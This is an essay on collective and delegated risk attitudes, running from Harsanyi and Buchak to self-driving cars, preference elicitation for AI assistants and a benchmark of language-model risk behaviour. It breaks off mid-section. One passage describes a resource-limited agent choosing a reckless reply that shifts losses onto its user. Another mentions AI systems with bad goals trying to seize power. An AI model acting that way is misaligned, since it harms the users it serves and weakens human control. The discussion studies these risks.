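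*Can we have a sensible definition of collective risk aversion?* (Hayashi 2020) shows that it is hard to say how cautious society should be. Hayashi sets two natural conditions. Society should become more risk-averse if individuals do, and it should prefer one lottery to another if everybody does. He proves that if both conditions hold and people's rankings of sure outcomes stay the same, society's attitude to risk must always match that of one particular person. When there are only three futures and Ruth and Tom rank them alike, an average of their utilities meets both conditions, so the problem must come from richer sets of choices.

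### Diamond's coin toss

In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond objected to the premise that society's preferences satisfy independence. Suppose there are two equally deserving patients and one dose of a drug, which would give either of them a utility of 1. Society should be indifferent about which of them gets it. By independence, it should also be indifferent between tossing a coin and giving the drug to the first patient. Most people think the coin toss is fairer. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, say that this judgment undermines Harsanyi's argument and similar arguments for utilitarianism.

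A defender of Harsanyi can reply, as Gustafsson did to Machina's example of the mother with one treat, that losing a fair draw is a different outcome from being passed over. The weighted sum is then higher for the coin toss if being passed over makes the second patient's life go worse, but it leaves out any unfairness that makes nobody's life worse.

Caring about how fairly a policy distributes chances can also lead to strange results. In *Assessing risky social situations*, the economist Marc Fleurbaey imagines a change in the climate that will either help people at extreme latitudes and hurt those near the equator, or do the reverse. Either way, wellbeing will be distributed much worse than it is now. But each person might gain, so nobody's expected utility has to fall, and a government that looked only at individual prospects would call the change harmless. Diamond's judgment is therefore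 a poor guide when a lottery gives everyone a fair chance but is certain to end badly. It also has little bearing on the choice between B and a gamble on A, since Ruth and Tom win or lose together.

### Does utility measure wellbeing?

Amartya Sen and John Weymark accept Harsanyi's mathematics but deny that it supports utilitarianism. The utilities in the theorem, like Ruth's 0.9 for B, may reflect a person's attitude to risk as well as how good the outcomes are.

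*Welfare and autonomy under risk* (Cibinel 2024) gives an example of two patients with a moderate illness. One medicine will fully cure one of them (a wellbeing of 10) and do nothing for the other (0), with an even chance of helping either. Another will partly cure both (5 each). Total wellbeing is 10 in every case. If each patient's utility is the square root of wellbeing, Harsanyi's sum with equal weights is about 4.5 for the partial cures and 3.2 for the full cure, but if utility is the square of wellbeing, the sums are 50 and 100. Harsanyi's rule therefore favors equality among cautious people and inequality among people who like risk, whereas a utilitarian would be indifferent.

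Broome answers that we may have no independent measure of wellbeing to compare with utility. We can easily say that one life is better than another, but it isn't clear what "twice as good" means until we know how to weigh a chance of one life against a chance of the other. If such quantities get their meaning from how we weigh chances, then utility measures wellbeing by definition. Ruth's utility of 0.9 would then mean that, for her, B is nine-tenths of the way from extinction to A in wellbeing.

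*Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (Thoma 2022) gives an example that makes Broome's view harder to accept. A patient who values every year of life equally must choose between losing two years for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 18. The average loss from the gamble is smaller, at 1.8 years, but refusing it seems reasonable. The patient can explain that all the years are equally valuable and that losing 18 of them isn't worth risking. On Broome's view, this explanation makes no sense. Health economists also mostly measure quality of life without mentioning risk, for instance by asking how many healthy years would be as good as a longer time with an illness.

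Whole futures, though, have no unit comparable to years of life. Ruth may have no way to say how much better A is than B except by saying what risks she would take. Broome's answer is therefore more plausible for the utilities in Ruth and Tom's dispute than for years of life.

Those utilities also cover the whole future, including other people's lives. If Ruth cares about Tom, Harsanyi's sum counts his wellbeing twice, once in his utility and once in hers. The theorem still holds, but the sum then combines people's views about the future and no longer just measures how well their lives go.

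### Buchak's cautious default

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't apply to people like Nora, who violate independence. In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Buchak (2017) asks how we should choose for them, starting with a choice for one person. An acquaintance has hurt his shoulder and is equally likely to have a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would leave him in moderate pain if he has a spasm and mild pain if he has a pulled muscle. Buchak thinks you may reasonably choose either treatment for yourself, but should choose ice for him if you don't know his attitude to risk.

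Under her Risk Principle, if you know someone's attitude to risk, you should use it when you choose for them. If you don't, you should assume they have the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. Tastes have no such default, so if you are buying ice cream for somebody, learning that most people like chocolate is a reason to buy it. But learning that most people would choose heat wouldn't justify choosing it for a stranger if a sizable minority would refuse.

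Her reason is that you owe people an explanation when another choice would have turned out better for them. If heat leaves your acquaintance in intense pain, it sounds irresponsible to say that heat might have given him relief. If ice leaves him in moderate pain, you can say that heat might have been much worse. Bad results need a stronger justification than good ones, so you should give them more weight. But you also owe an explanation to someone who does fairly well and could have done far better, so you shouldn't consider only the worst case.

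The shoulder example is an imperfect test of this. If the steps from relief to mild, moderate and intense pain are equal, heat and ice are equally good on average. But most people probably think the step to intense pain is the largest, and then someone who maximizes expected utility would also choose ice. Intuitions about deferring to other people's attitudes also differ. Thoma notes that the philosopher Luc Bovens thinks it perfectly reasonable to choose more cautiously for others than they would for themselves, even when they are rational and fully informed. She also cites a meta-analysis by Polman and Wu, who found that people's decisions for others have little to do with what they predict those others would choose. Buchak can say that people ought to defer more than they do, but she can't use their usual behavior to support that claim.

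Buchak applies the principle to a whole society with a thought experiment that Harsanyi used and the philosopher John Rawls made famous. People choose how to arrange society from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing who they will be. Suppose one policy gives 20% of people a utility of 1, 50% a utility of 4, 29% a utility of 6 and 1% a utility of 7, and another gives everyone 4. Harsanyi's chooser assumes an equal chance of being anyone and maximizes expected utility, so they choose the first policy, which averages 4.01. Rawls thinks that people behind the veil can't assign such chances and should make the worst position as good as possible, so they should choose the second policy.

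Buchak keeps Harsanyi's assumption that each person has an equal chance of being anyone, but replaces expected utility with REU. With Nora's risk function, the first policy is worth about 3.10, so the second is better. Unlike Rawls, someone with this risk function would choose the first policy over one that gave everyone 3. Buchak also has people behind the veil ignore any concern they have for one another, which avoids the double counting in Harsanyi's sum.

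Behind the veil of ignorance, everyone has the same cautious default attitude to risk, so they all agree. Afterward, people may take bigger risks with their own lives, but the government may not impose such risks on others just because some people like them. Buchak assumes without argument that each person behind the veil has an equal chance of being anyone, because this represents giving everyone's interests the same weight. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, objects to her reliance on this assumption.

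Buchak suggested in a 2019 article that it is reasonable to care five times as much about the worse half of the possibilities as about the better half, but not much more. Nora cares three times as much. If r(p) = pᵏ, Buchak's limit corresponds to a k of about 2.58. If B is halfway in value between extinction and A, someone at that limit would accept up to about a 23.5% risk of extinction for a chance at A, compared with 29% for Nora and 50% for a risk-neutral person.

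In the same article, Buchak extended the default to future people, whose attitudes to risk nobody can know, and used it to defend precaution about the climate. But with Pettigrew's numbers, the ranking of the two charities reverses at a k of about 1.41, so a donor who adopted her default would strongly prefer the Quiet End Foundation.

### When everyone prefers the worse policy

Respecting people's known attitudes to risk causes a problem of its own. The philosopher Simon Blessenohl showed in *Risk Attitudes and Social Choice* (2020) that we must sometimes choose between an option that everybody likes less and one that is certain to turn out worse. In a small example with Nora and Leo, Leo's risk function is r(p) = √p, so he likes risk. The table shows both people's wellbeing under two policies whose results depend on a fair coin.

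| | Nora, heads | Leo, heads | Nora, tails | Leo, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 5 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Second policy | 11 | 6 | 1 | 6 |

Suppose each values wellbeing in proportion to its amount. Nora gives the first policy an REU of 5 and the second an REU of 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 3.5. Leo gives the first about 7.1 and the second 6. Both prefer the first policy because it gives Nora a certain outcome and Leo a gamble.

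If the coin lands heads, however, the first policy leaves one person at 5 and the other at 10, while the second leaves them at 6 and 11. If it lands tails, the first leaves them at 0 and 5, and the second at 1 and 6. Either way, the worse-off position and the better-off position are each one unit higher under the second policy, so an impartial government would think that the second policy had turned out better. Nora and Leo prefer the worse policy, whereas Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's Ann and Bob, who shared Nora's attitude, preferred one of two equally good policies.

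The conflict can arise even if Nora and Leo satisfy independence. If they both maximized expected utility, and Nora's utility was the square root of her wellbeing while Leo's was the square of his, they would still both prefer the first policy. But the conflict disappears if they maximize expected utility and utility is the measure of wellbeing, as Broome holds. The numbers in the table would then be utilities, and both would prefer the second policy, which gives each of them 6 on average instead of 5. So the conflict arises only if utility and wellbeing differ, as Sen and Weymark pointed out they can, or if people reject expected utility.

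Cibinel would give up the assumption that only wellbeing matters to how good an outcome is. He returns to the two medicines. If both patients like risk, they prefer the medicine that will fully cure one of them, and respecting their preference means judging it better. Its two possible outcomes are equally good, so each must be better than two partial cures. If both patients are cautious, the same reasoning shows that two partial cures are better. The patients' wellbeing in each outcome is the same in both cases, so something else must matter. But Cibinel proves that any theory of this kind either fails to respect the value of wellbeing in an important way or gives some people's wellbeing priority because of their attitude to risk, even in choices that involve no risk. It is hard to see why a patient's claim to a medicine should depend on whether they like gambling. His earlier article *Risk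 Attitudes and Justifiability to Each* (2022) tries to resolve Blessenohl's dilemma by considering the complaints that people could make about a decision.

Pettigrew's rule would choose the second policy, because he combines people's attitudes into one risk function and applies it to total wellbeing. The totals are 17 or 7 under the second policy and 15 or 5 under the first, so the second is better under any risk function. In *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Mogensen objects that this is an odd way to respect Nora and Leo. If we use their attitudes because the choice must be justifiable to them, it can't be right to pick a policy they both reject.

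Pettigrew replies that any plausible theory sometimes overrides a unanimous preference, for instance when people prefer the same option only because they disagree about the probabilities. He also thinks that only the choice of a risk function has to be justifiable to the people affected. Morality may settle how good the outcomes are, and the evidence may settle the probabilities, but nothing else settles how much caution to use. Mogensen answers that, in cases like this, every risk function permits the option people reject, so appealing to their own risk function shows no particular concern for their attitudes. He also doubts that a utilitarian can make Pettigrew's argument, because if only producing good outcomes matters, there is no further reason to defer to anyone's attitude to risk.

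Mogensen seems to be right that Pettigrew's rule doesn't respect people's attitudes in the sense that made Buchak's principle attractive. That doesn't show that the government should choose the first policy, and he doesn't claim that it does. The conflict also can't arise in cases like Ruth and Tom's dispute, where each possible future is equally good for everyone in it. In those cases, a policy that always turned out better would be better for each person, so any sensible attitude to risk would favor it. But if A made some people rich and left others as they are, everyone could prefer a policy whose results were certain to be worse.

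### People who might never exist

Nora and Leo exist whichever policy the government chooses. But decisions about the long-run future also affect who will live, and Mogensen argues that respect for people's attitudes to risk gives no guidance in such cases.

To respect Nora's attitude to risk, we have to calculate the REU of her own prospects, which requires her to have a level of wellbeing in every possible outcome. Someone who never exists in some of the outcomes has no level of wellbeing there, not even zero, which is a level a living person can have. That person's REU is therefore undefined, and we can't add it to anyone else's.

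Such a person has no expected wellbeing either, but this doesn't matter under expected utility theory. If the population is fixed, we can average each person's wellbeing over the outcomes and then add across people, or add across people within each outcome and then average, and the result is the same. When the population varies, we can use the second method, because each outcome still has a total. Under REU, the two methods give different results, as they do for Nora and Leo, and only the first respects each person's attitude to risk.

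One reply is to count a person's absence as a wellbeing of zero. Mogensen doesn't find this credible, because someone who doesn't exist can't have a level of wellbeing. It would also make a cautious rule like Nora's give practically no weight to the possible happiness of almost everyone who might live in the distant future, and double weight to their possible misery. If a possible person has a one-in-a-million chance of existing, Nora's risk function counts the prospect of a good life for them only about one two-millionth as much as the prospect of an equally bad life. Almost everyone who might live in the distant future has a far smaller chance of existing than that.

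Another reply is to calculate each person's REU on the assumption that a particular population exists. We could add these up for each possible population and then use REU again to allow for our uncertainty about which population will exist. Timothy Luke Williamson devised a counterexample with three equally likely states, where everyone has Nora's risk function.

| | First state | Second state | Third state |
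|---|---|---|---|
| Afryea | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Beom-seok | does not exist | 0 | 10 |
| Csaba | 0 | 0 | does not exist |

In this option, each state has a different population. The totals are 4, 10 and 10, so its value is 4 + (2/3)² × 6, or about 6.67. A second option is the same except that Csaba also exists in the third state, with a wellbeing of 1. This change only adds a life worth living, so it can't make the option worse. But the second and third states now have the same population, so the rule combines them. If that population exists, Afryea and Beom-seok each have an even chance of 10 or 0, worth 2.5, and Csaba has an even chance of 1 or 0, worth 0.25. These add up to 5.25, so the second option's value is only 4 + (2/3)² × 1.25, or about 4.56.

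The rule fails because it treats a gamble as a single outcome, which REU doesn't allow. Mogensen knows of no rule that avoids such results and still respects people's attitudes to risk when the population is fixed.

### Caution for the living and for the long run

The remaining reply is to apply Buchak's default only to people who are certain to exist. Mogensen thinks this is perfectly reasonable. We may owe it to particular people to make choices that we can justify to them, and still have other, impersonal reasons to care about those who come later. But this restriction makes the default largely irrelevant to the distant future, because hardly anyone who might live then is certain to exist.

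The default still matters for people who are alive now, although it may not lead to much caution even for them. In Bostrom's simplest comparison, a risk-neutral person would accept a risk of death up to 97% for the chance to live 1,400 more years instead of 40. If we treat both lifespans as certain and value every year equally, someone at Buchak's limit would accept up to about 75%. When the possible gain is this large, it matters more whether later years are as valuable as earlier ones, which the default doesn't address.

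A government could also apply a cautious risk function to the total wellbeing of everyone who will ever live. Mogensen's argument doesn't rule this out, since every outcome has a total. But Buchak argued for caution on the grounds that we must be able to justify our choices to each person they affect, and we owe no justification to someone who never exists. The government would need another reason to be cautious, and caution could still favor either extinction or survival, depending on how likely the government thought lasting misery was.

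## Machines that take risks for their users

Like governments, the designers of self-driving cars, robot nurses and trading programs have to choose for people with different attitudes to risk. These machines take risks on somebody's behalf, and their designers have to decide how cautious to make them. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, argues that the right amount of caution depends on whose decision the machine is making. A self-driving car might stand in for the owner who would otherwise have been driving, the company that designs the whole fleet, or the officials who regulate it. She calls this the moral proxy problem.

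### One car and a whole fleet

In her example, a self-driving car is in the left lane of a British dual carriageway. A person is stumbling at the roadside, and a car with two passengers is coming up from behind in the right lane. If the self-driving car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing the person at the roadside. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of causing a crash that kills both passengers in the other car. Its own passenger is safe either way. Thoma also imagines an automated rescue center that can send a team to one of two accidents. At one, the team will certainly save one person. At the other, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody.

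Engineers usually give such a machine an objective function, which scores every outcome, and then program or train it to maximize its average score. If every life counts equally, the car changes lanes, because changing leads to 0.002 deaths on average and staying leads to 0.003. The rescue center takes the chance of saving three, because that saves 1.5 people on average.

Thoma thinks many people would choose the safer option in both cases, even with time to reflect, and that this is neither irrational nor immoral. The rescue example supports her better, because a risk-neutral center would have to try to save three even if the chance of success were only 34%, which seems too strict. The driver's caution is harder to agree with, because staying in the lane makes it three times as likely that somebody dies.

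The driver's caution also probably doesn't serve the people at risk. Suppose you are behind a veil of ignorance, equally likely to be the person at the roadside or either of the two passengers. Your chance of dying is 0.1% if the car stays in its lane and about 0.067% if it changes lanes. You will either live or die, so any attitude to risk that respects stochastic dominance favors the lower chance of dying. A driver who stays in the lane is averse to a high number of deaths, but this caution doesn't protect anyone behind the veil.

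A designer decides for every car at once. Thoma supposes that the same choice comes up many times, that the risks are independent, and that the machines must always choose the same way.

| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 lane choices | 300 deaths on average | 200 deaths on average |
| 100 rescues | 100 people saved | 150 people saved on average |

By her figures, staying in the lane has less than a 0.1% chance of causing fewer than 250 deaths, and changing lanes has about a 0.7% chance of causing more than 250. The first figure should be about 0.13%, but this doesn't affect her argument. She puts the chance that the riskier rescues save fewer than 100 people at under 0.5%, and it is actually about 0.04%. She concludes that a designer would be unreasonably cautious to choose the safer option, so each machine should be risk-neutral.

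It would take surprisingly few rescues for Nora to agree with her. If Nora's utility is proportional to lives saved, she gives a single attempt to save three people an REU of 0.75, so she prefers to save one person for certain. But if she decides on three independent rescues together, the three attempts have an REU of 3.09, slightly more than the 3 from saving one person each time for certain. As in Wilkinson's example, many more attempts are needed when the riskier option is only slightly better on average. With a 34% chance of saving three people, it would take about 27,000 attempts to bring the chance of doing worse than the safe option below 1%.

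### Who should decide

The owner and the designer can want different cars without either being inconsistent, because the owner never faces the choice 100,000 times. Some writers hope that such conflicts will disappear because everyone benefits from coordination. For example, owners might all agree to a compulsory setting that makes cars considerate if the alternative is that everyone picks a selfish one. Thoma replies that her cases offer no such benefit, because a compulsory setting doesn't change the odds in any single choice. A cautious owner therefore has no reason to agree to it.

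In favor of the owner, she points out that reasonable people disagree about risk, and that a state or company can stay neutral by leaving the decision to individuals. Cars could then come with a risk setting. It also seems unfair to hold owners responsible for choices they would have rejected. One reason to favor the designer is that the higher death toll would be a real result of the design. Luck also partly determines which owners' cars end up in dangerous situations, which is a reason to place responsibility with the designer.

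Respect for the owner's attitude seems a weak reason in the lane example, where the risk falls entirely on strangers. It is a much stronger reason when an assistant manages its user's own money or time.

If designers want to follow ordinary people's judgments, they need to ask people about risk. The Moral Machine website collected judgments about crashes from people around the world between 2016 and 2020, but Thoma notes in an essay on the same problem that it described every outcome as certain.

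### Rabin's theorem

Designers who have machines maximize expected utility will run into a problem if they try to respect the cautious rescuer by assuming that each further life saved adds less utility. Under this approach, caution about small gambles can require extreme caution about large ones, as the economist Matthew Rabin showed for money in a theorem published in 2000. If a woman who maximizes expected utility would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, however rich or poor she is, she must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount.

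A rough version of the proof goes as follows. Her refusal means that gaining $110 would add less utility than losing $100 would take away. If utility is concave, a dollar at the top of this $210 range is worth at most 10/11 as much to her as a dollar at the bottom. She would refuse the bet at any level of wealth, so the value of a dollar keeps falling by at least one-eleventh every $210. By the time she is $10,000 richer, an extra dollar is worth at most about 1% of what it is worth now. Even an unlimited gain is therefore worth no more than

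210 × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 2,310

times the present value of a dollar. In the other direction, the value of a dollar rises by at least a tenth every $210, so a loss of $1,680 costs her at least 2,400 times that value. She must refuse an even chance of losing $1,680 or gaining any amount. Rabin's tighter bounds bring the loss down to $1,000.

In the rescue example, suppose the rescuer would save one person for certain rather than take an even chance of saving three, however many people she had already saved. Under expected utility, she must then also prefer saving two people for certain to an even chance of saving everyone on Earth. Her first choice implies that the second and third lives together add less utility than the first, and the same holds for every later life and the two after it. Each life therefore adds less than half as much as the life two places before it. The third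 and fourth lives together add less than half as much as the first two, the fifth and sixth less than a quarter, and so on, so saving any number of people has less than twice the utility of saving two.

Thoma cites a similar, older result by Samuelson that refusing a single gamble is hard to reconcile, under expected utility, with accepting many of them together.

Nora's rule avoids Rabin's conclusion. If her utility is proportional to money, she refuses his small bet, which has an REU of −100 + 0.25 × 210 = −47.5, but accepts an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining more than $3,000. However, background risk can reverse her refusal of the small bet, as it did with Tarsney's gamble. She accepts the bet if the rest of her wealth follows a bell curve with a standard deviation above about $620, and few people can predict their finances that closely. People who turn down such bets are probably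 judging each one in isolation, so an assistant would misread them if it treated their refusals as a considered attitude to their whole wealth.

### When repetition doesn't help

In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) also argue that repetition makes caution less sensible. They suggest that even cautious people might start to behave like expected-utility maximizers if AI systems let them make important choices far more often.

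They also observe that automated systems are often correlated, and mention sudden crashes in markets dominated by high-speed trading programs. Thoma's argument assumes that the risks are independent, but machines that run the same software share its flaws. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a flaw in the rescue software makes every attempt to save three people fail. Otherwise, each attempt has a 5/9 chance of success, so the overall chance of success is still 50%. The riskier policy now has about a 10% chance of saving fewer people than the safer one, and more attempts won't reduce it.

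If f is the chance of a shared flaw and the overall chance of success stays at 50%, Nora's REU over very many attempts is about 1.5 × (1 − f) per attempt. She takes the risk only if f is below one-third. If f is 50%, all the attempts succeed or fail together, and her REU per attempt is 0.75, the same as for a single rescue. A designer therefore needs to know how likely the machines are to fail together, as well as how often each one fails.

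Humanity has only one future, so a government that gambles B for a chance of A can't average the results over many tries, unless we count the distant civilizations in Wilkinson's argument. Repeating the gamble would make things worse, as with Cowen's bet, because extinction, unlike a failed rescue, also wipes out earlier gains.

Small risks add up in the same way across users. Suppose a million copies of an assistant each do something that has a one-in-a-million chance of ending humanity. Each user might think the risk negligible, but together the copies have about a 63% chance of ending humanity. If extinction also wipes out the benefits of every use, even a risk-neutral designer should demand about 1.7 times as much benefit per use as a single user would. In this case, considering all the copies together is a reason for more caution.

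### Copying the user or fixing an attitude

When an assistant works for one person and the risks are mainly that person's own, it could take the risks its user would take. Clatterbuck and colleagues, whose work OpenAI funded, distinguish proxy agents from off-the-shelf tools. A proxy agent represents its user and copies the user's attitude to risk as closely as possible. With an off-the-shelf tool, the developers fix or tightly limit the attitude to risk and publish the tool's track record, and users choose from a menu. Pension savers already choose this way. In figures from the brokerage Charles Schwab for 1970 to 2014, a conservative model portfolio returned 8.1% a year with a maximum loss of 14%, while an aggressive one returned 10% with a maximum loss of 44.4%. No portfolio on the menu is all stocks or all bonds, because experts have already ruled out those extremes.

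Which kind is better depends partly on why people care about risk. Suppose your financial adviser secretly stakes your retirement savings on a wild bet and wins. If you value caution only as a way to get money, you have lost nothing you value. But if you care about avoiding such risks for its own sake, the adviser has harmed you even though you are richer. A proxy makes more sense when people care about risk in this second way, and also when the assistant speaks for its user, for instance by sending emails or arranging meetings.

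Copying a user's risk attitude can go wrong even when the assistant has identified it correctly. A self-driving car might go 30 miles an hour over the speed limit for someone who hates being late, because that gives the best chance of arriving on time. An investor who avoids risk in every purchase will almost certainly retire with less money, although a poor retirement may be what the investor fears most. This is Thoma's problem within a single life. An assistant that makes thousands of small, independent choices for a cautious user should usually be close to risk-neutral in each and apply the user's caution to the total.

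Developers who don't know a user's attitude to risk still have to pick a default. Buchak would have them choose the most cautious reasonable attitude. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that depriving people of a good chance also harms them, and that giving losses more weight than missed gains already assumes risk aversion. They say Buchak doesn't justify this asymmetry, but they overlook her argument that a bad result is harder to justify to the person who suffers it. They are right, though, that a client can also complain that an adviser was too timid.

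A developer who offers a menu must also decide how wide a range of options to include. Clatterbuck and colleagues doubt that a responsible developer could offer a financial assistant that puts all of a user's money into lottery tickets, even if the user wants that.

### Asking people about risk

A proxy has to find out how cautious its user is. Economists often measure this with a list of paired lotteries. In one by Charles Holt and Susan Laury, the first choice is between a 10% chance of $2.00 (otherwise $1.60) and a 10% chance of $3.85 (otherwise $0.10). The chance of the higher prize rises by ten percentage points in each later pair. A risk-neutral person chooses the safer lottery four times and then switches to the riskier one, while a cautious person switches later.

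Clatterbuck and colleagues think an assistant shouldn't rely on such answers. People are more cautious with real money than they predict, and they become more cautious as the stakes rise only when the money is real. They are also more cautious when selling a lottery than when buying one. An assistant can't correct for these differences by adjusting everyone's score by the same amount, because people who look more cautious than others on one test may look less cautious on another.

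Simple self-reports seem to do better. Thomas Dohmen and his co-authors surveyed about 22,000 people in Germany and found that asking how willing they were to take risks in general gave a fairly reliable measure of their risk attitudes. The answers predicted what people did in experiments with real payoffs, as well as whether they smoked, how many traffic offenses they had committed and what occupation they had chosen. An assistant may also be able to look at a record of the user's past choices, for instance in a trading app. These are the same kind of choices the assistant will make, and the user doesn't have to remember them.

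Self-reports can be inaccurate because people forget and describe themselves flatteringly. A record of trades doesn't show which alternatives the user considered, so an assistant may infer a preference from a choice the user never thought about. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest starting with a broad category based on self-reports and refining it with questions about particular decisions. They advise against building in any one formal theory, such as expected utility, REU or prospect theory, because none describes everyone and the same person may choose differently in different situations.

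An assistant can't learn much from any of this about a user's attitude to risks to humanity's future. Dohmen's team found correlations of about 0.5 between people's reported attitudes to risk in different areas, such as driving, health and money, so a person's attitude in one area accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in another. Extinction differs from driving much more than money does, and no user has a track record of choices about it.

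### Two explanations for the same answer

Even honest and consistent answers may not reveal why a person is cautious. Suppose a user values an even chance of $100 or nothing at $40. She may value every dollar equally but give the chance of winning a weight of only 0.4, so that r(0.5) = 0.4. Or she may maximize expected utility, with a utility of x^0.757 for x dollars, which gives $40 half the utility of $100.

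The assistant could ask her about other chances and other prizes. If her risk function is a power of p, r(0.5) = 0.4 means that r(p) = p^1.32, and she values a probability p of winning X dollars at p^1.32 × X. With the concave utility function and no weighting, she values it at p^(1/0.757) × X. These amounts are the same, since 1/0.757 is 1.32, so the two explanations agree on every gamble that offers a single prize or nothing.

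They come apart when she is sure to win something. For an even chance of $100 or $200, the weighting explanation gives

100 + 0.4 × (200 − 100) = $140,

while the concave utility function gives

(0.5 × 100^0.757 + 0.5 × 200^0.757)^(1/0.757) ≈ $148.

A mixture of the two is also possible. With a utility of x^0.9 and r(p) = p^1.19, she gives the same answers to all the single-prize questions and values the new gamble at about $143. The assistant has to tell these possibilities apart using differences of a few dollars, but people's answers often vary by more than that from day to day.

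The concave function also works only if the user treats her winnings separately from everything else she owns. If she has $50,000 and counts it along with her winnings, γ (the measure of curvature in Jones's models) would have to be about 400 for her to value the first gamble at $40, whereas Jones used values between 1 and 3. This is Rabin's problem again, and it makes ordinary concave utility of wealth an unlikely explanation.

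Suppose the assistant asks what chance of A, with extinction otherwise, is as good as getting B for certain. This question has the same weakness, because it also offers a single prize or nothing. To separate utility from weighting, the assistant needs to ask about gambles in which humanity survives even in the worst case.

### Learning from what people do

Researchers have also tried to infer attitudes to risk from behavior using inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer people's goals from their actions. Most of these methods assume that people are risk-neutral, so they wrongly treat caution as a difference in goals. If a human coordinator sends the team to save one person for certain, a risk-neutral model fits her choice only if she values that person at least one and a half times as much as each of the three others.

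In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017) infer a person's goals and attitude to risk together, allowing for anything from risk neutrality to considering only the worst case. They tested the method on ten people in a simulated driving game, where it described the players' behavior better than a risk-neutral model did, especially when a collision was possible. *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017) recovers the parameters of simulated passengers' risk preferences in a ride-sharing model that uses real-world data.

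A better fit doesn't show which explanation of caution is right. In *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, Lazzati and Metelli (2024) represent a person's attitude to risk through the utility function. They prove that behavior identifies this function only partly, and that watching the person in several environments helps. In *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) instead assume that people act on distorted probabilities. An assistant using the first approach would conclude that the user who answered $40 has concave utility, while one using the second would conclude that she gives bad outcomes extra weight.

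A system can learn faster if it chooses what to ask. Chen and colleagues select situations that are likely to show the limits of a person's caution. *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (2023) also uses questions, but makes the problem solvable by assuming that the true attitude is one of a finite list of candidates. If the true attitude is not on the list, the method can only find the nearest candidate. The most informative situations may also be dangerous. According to the 2017 work on ride-sharing, people may withdraw altogether if a system exposes them to high risks to learn from them.

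### When the machine has less to lose

An assistant may take the wrong risks even if its developers have correctly described what the user wants. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study agents that must stop when they run out of a resource, such as money or a user's patience. The designers give these agents no attitude to risk and have them maximize total reward, but the chance of having to stop makes them cautious or reckless.

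In their example, an assistant has one reply left, and the user's remaining patience is 10. The outcome is worth 10 if the user is satisfied, 1 if neutral, −20 if dissatisfied and −100 if very dissatisfied.

| Reply | Possible results | Average for the user | Average for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Give a moderate answer | 90% chance of 10, 10% chance of −20 | 7 | 8 |
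| Give an extremely detailed answer | 95% chance of 10, 5% chance of −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

The conversation ends when patience reaches zero, so the agent can lose at most 10. It therefore gives the extremely detailed answer, although the moderate one is better for the user, who bears the whole loss. With these numbers, the agent makes this choice on its last reply whenever the user's patience is below 50. Economists call this limited liability, and it gives the owners of a nearly bankrupt company a similar reason to gamble.

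If the agent has many replies left but the user has little patience, it tends to be too cautious instead. It asks for more detail because a safe reply keeps the conversation going and lets it earn more later. When the user has plenty of patience, it gives the moderate answer. The same agent with the same goal can therefore look reckless, timid or risk-neutral, so an assistant's choices in one situation are a poor guide to what it will do in another.

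Developers can't solve this by increasing the penalty for a very dissatisfied user, because the agent loses only 10 whether the reward is −100 or −1,000,000. Jarne Ornia and colleagues propose rewarding safe results instead. If the reward for a neutral user were above 9, the agent would ask for more detail. But that reply would be worth only 1 to the user, while the moderate answer would be worth 7. To make the agent give the moderate answer, the developers would have to reward it for leaving the user dissatisfied, which could cause problems in other situations.

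This result depends on the agent's objective ending with the conversation. If the developers can measure the harm afterward and penalize the agent for all of it, the penalty works again. That may be possible for a bad answer or a financial loss, but not when the harm appears years later or nobody can trace it to the agent.

A similar conflict arises if an agent plans over a shorter period than its user cares about. In one calculation, the agent took a risky action when it planned 100 steps ahead, but not when it planned 200 steps ahead. Developers may therefore change how much risk an assistant takes by changing how far ahead it plans, even if its goals stay the same.

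## AI systems that are cautious about their own resources

The agents that Jarne Ornia and colleagues studied became timid or reckless although nobody had given them an attitude to risk. The same may be true of large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models on large amounts of human writing and then on examples of good answers, and either kind of training could make them more or less cautious. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues measured how cautious the resulting models are in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (2026). Other researchers want developers to make AI systems cautious on purpose, at least with their own money and computing power, so that a system with bad goals would rather take a small salary than try to seize power.

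### How current models choose

In the basic test, a model chooses between a sure amount and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, where tokens are points in a game. The sure amount ranges from 5 to 15 tokens, and the model answers each version of the question 50 times. The researchers fit a curve to how often the model takes the sure amount. The model's certainty equivalent is the sure amount at which the curve crosses 50%.

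The gamble averages 10 tokens, so a risk-neutral model should have a certainty equivalent of 10. Mikaelson and colleagues instead count about 9.5 as neutral, probably because of how models break ties. A model that compares averages and takes the sure amount when the two are equal will choose the gamble over a sure 9 tokens but not over a sure 10, so the curve crosses halfway between them, at 9.5. A model that valued the gamble at 9.3 would make the same choices, so the test can't detect very slight caution.

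OpenAI's full-size models have moved toward risk neutrality, with certainty equivalents of 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The smaller versions moved less steadily. The smallest version's certainty equivalent, for example, fell from 8.97 in the GPT-4 generation to 7.06 in GPT-5.4, but by GPT-5.6 all three sizes were within half a token of 9.5.

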